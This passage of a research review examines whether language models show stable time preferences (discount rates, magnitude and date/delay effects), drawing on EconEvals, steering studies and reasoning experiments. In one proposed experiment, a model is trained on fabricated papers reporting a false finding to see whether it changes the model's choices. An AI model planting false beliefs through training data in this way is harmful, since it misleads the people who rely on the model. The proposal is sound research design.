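| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

These figures come from a regression that holds the other features of the problem at typical values. OLMo 2 looks far more patient than Mistral Small 3.1 when selling an asset but less patient when looking for a job, so even the ranking of the models depends on the story.

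Recall may be part of the reason. In early tests, many models immediately identified the job-search version as a standard problem in economics. Cook and colleagues suggest that this knowledge raised some models' apparent patience and lowered others'. But the stories also differ in vocabulary, so word associations could have had the same effect.

Their other experiment, on dividing money between two people, has the same ambiguity. Most models offered the other player a substantial share, and some cited research on fairness. When the researchers presented the problem as a currency trade, offers fell towards zero. The new wording disguised the famous experiment, but it also removed the social setting, so either change could explain the lower offers.

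Asking a model to play a particular person had little effect on how patient its answers were. Differences between the invented people explained at most about 6 percent of the variation in job-search answers. If the models were simulating respondents in detail, we would expect a cautious librarian and a risk-taking entrepreneur to answer differently. The researchers point out that the descriptions may not have conveyed patience clearly enough, so this result is only weak evidence against simulation.

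Adding a direction associated with risk tolerance to Phi 4's internal activity moved its δ over a wide range, up to about 0.85. The same method barely affected Gemma 3, although Gemma 3's patience still changed with the story.

Leng and Nguyen also report a link between risk and time preferences in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*. They compared the models' internal activity on prompts that led to cautious and to bold answers, and found a direction in that activity that ordered the models' choices between lotteries. Pushing a model along this direction towards risk seeking lowered its discount rate, and pushing it towards caution raised the rate. The same intervention only weakly affected how the models shared money, so social preferences seem largely separate.

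The full title says that the link between risk aversion and patience "mirrors human biases", but the abstract reports that greater risk aversion goes with less patience, whereas more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. This counts against simple copying of human preferences. The model's pattern also makes sense, since a later payment may never arrive and a cautious chooser might want the money now. A model that reasoned this way would have preferences about risk and time that were connected, though not necessarily stable.

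The work on Qwen3-4B shows that a model can have parts that influence its patience without valuing dated payments coherently, so finding an internal mechanism is not enough to show that the model has preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used four methods to find the parts of the model involved in choosing between the short and long term, and all four pointed to layers 17 to 35. Adding a long-term direction at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Yet when the same model was given a deadline, it chose a payment that would arrive too late about half the time.

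Irrelevant material can also change a model's financial choices with little change in its stated beliefs. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models images unrelated to the payoffs before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' estimates of how likely the risky asset was to be good. If associations affect discounting in the same way, a model could correctly state a payment's date and probability and still choose differently because of the words around it.

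### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test recall by inventing an anomaly. They would write realistic papers reporting a false finding, such as that people are more patient with sums divisible by seven. They would then train one copy of an open model on these papers and another copy on the same papers with the finding removed. If only the first copy becomes more patient with $140 than with $141, published findings can change a model's choices. The researcher could train a third copy on stories in which sums divisible by seven appear in scenes about planning ahead. If that copy showed the same effect, associations would be enough to change a model's choices.

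Comparing base models with their tuned versions would help show when in training the effects arise. If a base model already shows a magnitude effect, learning to continue text is enough to produce it. If the effect appears or disappears only after instruction tuning, the later training must play a part, perhaps through examples of financial advice. Scoring both versions by the probability of each option's full text would keep a difference in following instructions from being mistaken for a difference in patience.

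To test whether the model is simulating people, the researcher could ask in separate prompts what it chooses, what most people would choose, and what a financial adviser would recommend. Cases where the model is wrong about people are the most useful. For example, it might predict that most people would take $100 now over $130 in a year, when most would wait. If its own choices match its mistaken predictions across many such questions, simulation explains them better than recall of the actual results.

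To separate word associations from calculation, a researcher must change the wording but keep the numbers. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five models the same gamble in several stories, and then as a purely mathematical expression. The equivalent for intertemporal choice would be "100 at t = 0 or 120 at t = 12". Bare symbols may themselves encourage a model to calculate, so the researcher should add a version in ordinary sentences with invented words for the currency and the units of time. If the magnitude effect appears with symbols but not with invented words, or the reverse, neither word associations nor calculation is a sufficient explanation alone.

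Finally, a stable valuation should predict a model's answers to different kinds of question. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that four recent models often chose a safer gamble but gave a higher value to a riskier one. A researcher could run a similar test for discounting by estimating a model's discount rates from its choices, then using them to predict the sums it gives in matching tasks and how it divides a budget. The matching and budget tasks should use new sums and wordings, because a flexible enough discount curve can fit almost any single set of answers.

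## Whether consistency improves with scale and reasoning

Much of the evidence for unstable preferences comes from old or small models. GPT-3.5 ignored the interest on offer, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters chose payments by their position in the question. Models that are larger, newer or reason before answering might do better, but researchers have defined "better" in at least three ways.

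### Three meanings of improvement

A model's answers can be judged on three criteria: within-frame consistency (under a single wording), across-frame consistency (when only the wording changes), and similarity to people's answers. Similarity matters if the model is to stand in for human participants.

A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. Suppose a model always discounts at 40 percent for delays and 25 percent for dates, as in the earlier example. It is perfectly consistent within each frame but not across frames, and it resembles people. A model that discounts at 5 percent under both wordings is consistent in both senses but resembles people less. Because people show a date/delay effect, a model cannot become more human-like in this respect without becoming less consistent across frames.

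Steadier answers also make small effects easier to see. If a model's switching sum varies between $105 and $115, it is easy to miss that dates lower it by $2. Once the switching sum is steady to within a dollar, the same difference is obvious. A newer model could therefore seem to have developed an anomaly that its noisier predecessor also had.

### Steadier discount rates in newer models

The best evidence that within-frame consistency has improved comes from the February 2026 version of *EconEvals*, which tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and explained its choice. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in steps of $1. The experimenters asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the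 repetitions.

The experimenters then searched for the interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A chooser with a fixed rate always takes the $100 when the later payment is below some sum and always waits when it is above, so a graph of its choices is a single step. For each candidate rate, they measured the average gap, d, between how often the model chose to wait and the step for that rate. The rate with the smallest gap is the model's implied discount rate, and 1 − d at that rate is its reliability score.

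Suppose a model never waits a year for $103 or less, waits half the time for $104 to $107, and always waits for $108 or more. The best-fitting step is off by a half at four of the 20 sums, so d is 0.1 and the reliability score is 0.9. A model that always picks the first option waits half the time at every sum, because the experimenters reverse the order of the options, so it scores only 0.5.

A model that always waits would get a perfect score, as it would on the Kirby questionnaire. A separate competency check tests whether a model can respond to the numbers at all. It states an interest rate between 1 and 20 percent and asks the model to choose accordingly at the two sums just below the correct switching point and the two just above. For example, $100 grows to $110.52 in a year at 10 percent, compounded continuously, so the model has to choose correctly at $109, $110, $111 and $112.

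The 15 models given this check scored between 0.94 and 1. Reliability was 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and at least 0.80 for every other model. Newer models tended to be more reliable, and release date accounted for 52 percent of the variation between models. The table gives the implied annual rates, in percent, for eight of the models.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall reliability |
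|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.98 |

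Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 discounted at about 5 percent regardless of the delay, which is close to exponential discounting. A cautious financial adviser might use roughly the same rate, and the models were prompted to decide on a user's behalf.

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, including size, training data and reasoning, so the trend with release date does not show which change helped. Reasoning does not seem to be necessary for a high score. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, scored 0.94, the same as o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same month. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.95 with its reasoning mode off, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored only 0.84 with reasoning on. But every model was prompted to think through its decision, so even the models without a reasoning mode may have worked out the return before choosing.

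The overall reliability score also falls if a model's discount rate changes with the delay. Gemini 3 scored at least 0.89 at each of the four delays separately, but lower when a single rate had to fit them all. A flawless hyperbolic discounter would lose points too. The score therefore measures both how cleanly a model switches and how close it is to exponential discounting.

One variation comes close to testing consistency across frames. The experimenters gave the user one of 36 names and repeated the questions with six models. Differences between models explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the rates, and the names explained about 0.3 percent. The small effect of names is reassuring, but a name is an irrelevant detail that leaves the description of the payments unchanged, whereas replacing a delay with a date redescribes them.

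*EconEvals* cannot reveal any of the four effects. Every question starts from $100, states the time as a delay and compares single payments. Unlike CogBench, it includes no questions about money owed.

### A fixed cost in Gemini 3's answers

Gemini 3's high rate for one month hints at a magnitude effect. In one trial out of 20, the model took $100 now over $105 in a month. It wrote that the annual return was very high, but that "the absolute difference is only $5", which would not make the wait worthwhile for most users. An earlier section predicted that a model that works out the interest rate should show less of a magnitude effect, but here the model noted the high rate and still gave weight to the dollar amount.

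*EconEvals* suggests that such a model may be anticipating a cost of switching, and mentions hyperbolic discounting as the alternative. The published rates are enough for a rough comparison. Take the earlier agent with a fixed cost of waiting, now with a cost of b dollars and a discount rate r, compounded continuously. To give up $100 now, it needs a sum y after t years such that

y·e^(−rt) − b = 100

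and its implied discount rate is therefore

ln(y/100) / t = r + ln(1 + b/100) / t

The second term is large for short waits and close to zero for long ones. The table compares Gemini 3's rates with this formula, using r = 10 percent and b = $1.25, and with a hyperbola that matches the one-month rate.

| Delay | Gemini 3's rate | Fixed cost | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24.8% | 24.9% | 24.8% |
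| 6 months | 12.4% | 12.5% | 23.6% |
| 1 year | 12.0% | 11.2% | 22.4% |
| 5 years | 9.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |

The fixed-cost model fits much better. It has two adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has only one, but no other value of k would make the hyperbola fit, because its implied rate halves between one month and six months only when the rates are in the hundreds of percent. GPT-4o's rates follow the same pattern, with a fixed cost of about 63 cents and a rate of about 5 percent.

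Present bias would fit Gemini 3's rates just as well. A β of 0.988 takes the same share of the later payment at every delay, and when the immediate sum is always $100, a fixed share looks the same as a fixed number of dollars. Repeating the *EconEvals* questions with other sums would distinguish the two explanations and take little extra work. With a fixed cost of $1.25, the one-month rate would be about 150 percent for $10 and about 10 percent for $10,000, a strong magnitude effect. With present bias, it would stay at about 25 percent for both.

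### More human-like answers in larger models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that newer and larger models were less rational about preferences. They gave 12 models from 2022 to 2024 classic questions from psychology. From each of four developers, they chose a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one.

In their question about time, the model chooses between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically take the $100 today but wait for the $110 in 31 days, a reversal that a constant discount rate rules out. The researchers asked each model 100 times. GPT-4's answers were rational every time. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human pattern every time, and Llama 3 70B gave it 93 times.

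Bini and colleagues label this reversal hyperbolic discounting, but a simple hyperbola produces it only with an extreme k, since someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow must have a k above 0.10 a day. On the Kirby questionnaire, the control group in the heroin study had an average k of 0.013, and the models in the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues were all below 0.005. A hyperbolic chooser with any of these values would wait for the $110 both times. A beta-delta chooser reverses as long as β is below about 0.91, so present bias is the more plausible description.

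Recall is also a plausible explanation. The question comes from the review by Frederick and colleagues, where it illustrates this reversal, and larger models probably memorize more of their training text. The researchers suspect training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like, but they tested neither explanation.

The trends with model size and generation are averages over six preference questions. Only one of these concerns choices over time, so the averages do not establish a trend for such choices. The other five concern risk, ambiguity or shopping. The newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely than older models to answer rationally and 27 points more likely to answer as people do. They were also 33 points less likely than smaller models of the same generation to answer rationally and 22 points more likely to answer as people do, although the 22-point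 difference was not statistically significant.

Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 percentage points, and telling them to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered it by about the same amount. Expected utility is a theory of choice under risk, so the first instruction gave the models no guidance about discounting, and the average effect may not apply to the question about time.

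In a longer prompt for three questions about risk, the researchers summarized the biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described in 1979 and told the models to avoid them. The share of rational answers was 29 percentage points lower than with the short instruction. Experimenters who test discounting should therefore be careful about naming an effect in the prompt, even to warn against it.

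### The same model in two experiments

Both studies tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, though perhaps not the same version. In *EconEvals*, its choices over one month fitted a discount rate of 12.4 percent a year, so it tended to give up $100 now for about $101 a month later. In the experiment by Bini and colleagues, it chose $100 today over $110 tomorrow all 100 times.

If a model prefers more money to less and sooner to later, no discount curve can produce both results. If it prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, it must also prefer $100 today to $110 in a month, and therefore to $101 in a month. Gemini's choices in *EconEvals* were noisy, with a reliability of 0.78 at that delay, but noise cannot explain why it refused a far better offer every time.

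In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to advise a user and explain its thinking. In the second, it was asked to choose for itself, answer both parts in one reply, and follow a template that put the choice before the explanation. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed. The model's answers in the second experiment were perfectly regular, but only for that way of asking, so their regularity doesn't help establish how patient the model is.

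### Written reasoning in small models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the models' reasoning and kept the rest of the task the same, which *EconEvals* did not do. Without reasoning, the models that looked patient on the Kirby questionnaire were no more consistent than people. The fitted k predicted 89 to 93 percent of their answers, compared with 96 percent for human controls.

The researchers also searched for the two Qwen models' switching sums with and without asking the models to reason first. They searched up to 20 times the immediate sum.

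| Model | Reasoning first | Items with a switch | Median k on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |

Reasoning made the smaller model less responsive to money. On most items it rejected every later sum, including $620 in seven days instead of $31 today, so it had no measurable discount rate on those items. The larger model switched on slightly more items when it reasoned, and its average k hardly changed (0.084 without reasoning and 0.086 with it). The medians are hard to compare because each covers a different set of items.

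This study's summary describes the 8-billion-parameter model as becoming "paradoxically" patient when it reasons. That result comes from the heroin-user persona, under which the model chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, and explained that the delay might help with impulse control. With no persona, there is little sign that reasoning made the model more patient.

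The answers did not always follow from the reasoning, either. Qwen3-4B, also playing a heroin user, wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. On another item, it gave almost the same argument for taking $47 immediately whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but it chose the $47 in the first case and the $925 in the second. An experimenter who reads only the explanations would therefore misjudge some of the model's choices.

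These are small models, and asking them to reason is different from the long training that produces a reasoning model. Still, the results show that writing more text before answering does not by itself make the answer more coherent.

### The deadline test

Large models did much better on a question that has a correct answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 versions of a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Most versions included a deadline by which the money had to be useful. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

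The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the $20,000 at least 95 percent of the time. Most open models with 4 billion parameters or fewer chose it less than half the time. The original Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, chose it 24 percent of the time. It chose the ten-year payment 55 percent of the time with a one-year deadline, 82 percent with two years and 92 percent with five. A longer deadline seems to have made it favor the later payment, regardless of whether the money would arrive by then. Reasoning was not enough to produce coherent choices at this size, since a version of the same model that always reasons also failed to choose coherently.

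The researchers doubt that the Claude models reason about the deadline. These models almost never chose the ten-year payment when the deadline was under ten years and almost always chose it when the deadline was exactly ten years, a pattern the researchers call a simple cutoff rule. But a model that correctly checked whether the payment would arrive in time would make the same choices, because the later payment was always due in ten years. Moving that payment to, say, 15 years and setting a deadline of 12 would distinguish the two, because a model with a fixed ten-year cutoff would then choose money that comes too late.

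With deadlines of 20 or 50 years, both payments arrived in time, and the smaller Claude models began to choose based on the order of the options. GPT-5.4 also became less consistent, giving the same answer in both orders 100 percent of the time with a one-year deadline but only 73 percent with a 50-year deadline.

### Gambles and waiting

Tak and colleagues found the clearest benefit from reasoning, mostly in choices that do not involve time. They tested models against four axioms that together imply expected utility:

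- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities do not cause sudden jumps in preference.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not reverse the choice between them.

Models complied with the axioms of expected utility theory more often when they reasoned first, across several developers and model sizes. Of these axioms, completeness and transitivity also matter for choices between dated payments, but continuity and independence are about gambles.

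With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B made risky choices almost as a textbook decision maker would. It switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded that sum. It also weighted outcomes nearly in proportion to their stated probabilities and showed little loss aversion.

The same model went wrong when the choice was about waiting. The surface that Tak and colleagues fitted to such choices has the formula

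P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d·d + b_r·r)

where d is the delay, r is the premium for waiting, and σ converts the total into a probability. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at a premium of

r* = −(b₀ + b_d·d) / b_r

For anyone who prefers more money and shorter waits, b_d is negative and b_r is positive, so r* rises with the delay. For Qwen3-4B, r* fell as the delay grew, so the model accepted less compensation for a longer wait. For Qwen3-8B, r* rose as expected, although the model barely discounted rewards over short delays. This is some evidence that consistency improves with size, but it comes from a single pair of models.

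Ge and colleagues (2026) also studied risky choice, and found that reasoning models' choices did not depend on whether a question described outcomes as gains or losses. Training in mathematics is a likely cause. These models are more consistent across frames, and it would be natural to expect the same for choices over time.

Scale and reasoning may not make a model's intertemporal choices more consistent. A question about a gamble contains everything needed to calculate the expected value, so a model that is good at arithmetic has an obvious rule to follow however the gamble is described. But a question about $100 today or $110 in six months doesn't include a discount rate. The model can work out that waiting earns 21 percent a year, but it still has to decide whether that is enough, and the wording can influence that decision.

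Without other instructions, the reasoning models that Tak and colleagues tested on gambles maximised their expected gains. The same rule would not help with guaranteed payments, because a model following it would always choose the larger sum, however long the wait. The model would show no magnitude or date/delay effect and would look perfectly consistent, but only because it ignored time.

The result from gambles also bears on only some of the four effects. Its closest counterpart is the date/delay effect, because describing one payment by its date or its delay is like describing one outcome as a gain or a loss. But to be consistent across dates and delays, the model must also know today's date and count forward from it correctly. The sign effect compares receiving money with paying it, and a model unaffected by wording could still treat those differently.

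Reasoning may even make a model easier to influence. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to feel fear, it stopped gambling almost entirely, even when the odds were good. In its reasoning, the model used the emotion as a premise to justify the safe option. They conclude that the mechanisms that make models more rational also make them more sensitive to emotional prompts. This is not a failure of description invariance, because an instruction to be afraid changes more than the wording. But a discounting prompt that mentions an urgent bill or a child's future could affect a reasoning model similarly.

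### Questions with and without a correct answer

The findings conflict less if we distinguish between questions whose answer follows from the prompt and questions where the model has to supply a preference. The large models did well on all the questions of the first kind, which included applying a stated interest rate, meeting a deadline and comparing expected values. Bini and colleagues likewise found that newer and larger models gave more correct answers to ten questions about probability and evidence, even as their preferences became more human-like.

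A model can do well on questions that have a correct answer and still be inconsistent when the choice depends on its own preferences. *EconEvals* gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 0.97 when it supplied the interest rate, but only 0.80 for reliability when the model had to use a rate of its own. In tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every deadline question right when only one payment could arrive in time. With no deadline, it chose the ten-year payment 94 percent of the time when that option was presented second and 17 percent when it was presented first. The model could evidently compare dates and sums, but it had no settled preference between the two payments.

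Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 changed their answers much less when the options swapped places, so some recent models are also more consistent on this kind of question. But swapping the options is an easy test of across-frame consistency. A model could pass it and still discount an outcome less when its timing is given as a date rather than a delay.

A researcher could separate the effects of scale and reasoning by testing one family of open models in several sizes, each with a reasoning mode that can be turned on and off. Every version would answer the same questions, worded with delays and with dates, at $100 and at $10,000. The reliability score for each wording would measure within-frame consistency, and the gap between the delay and date rates would measure across-frame consistency. If reliability rose from 0.80 to 0.98 with size but the gap stayed at five percentage points, larger models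 would be more consistent within each wording but just as sensitive to the change in wording. Asking people the same questions would show whether the models' gap was larger or smaller than theirs.

The experiment should also include the strongest current models, since the newest ones in *EconEvals* date from November 2025.
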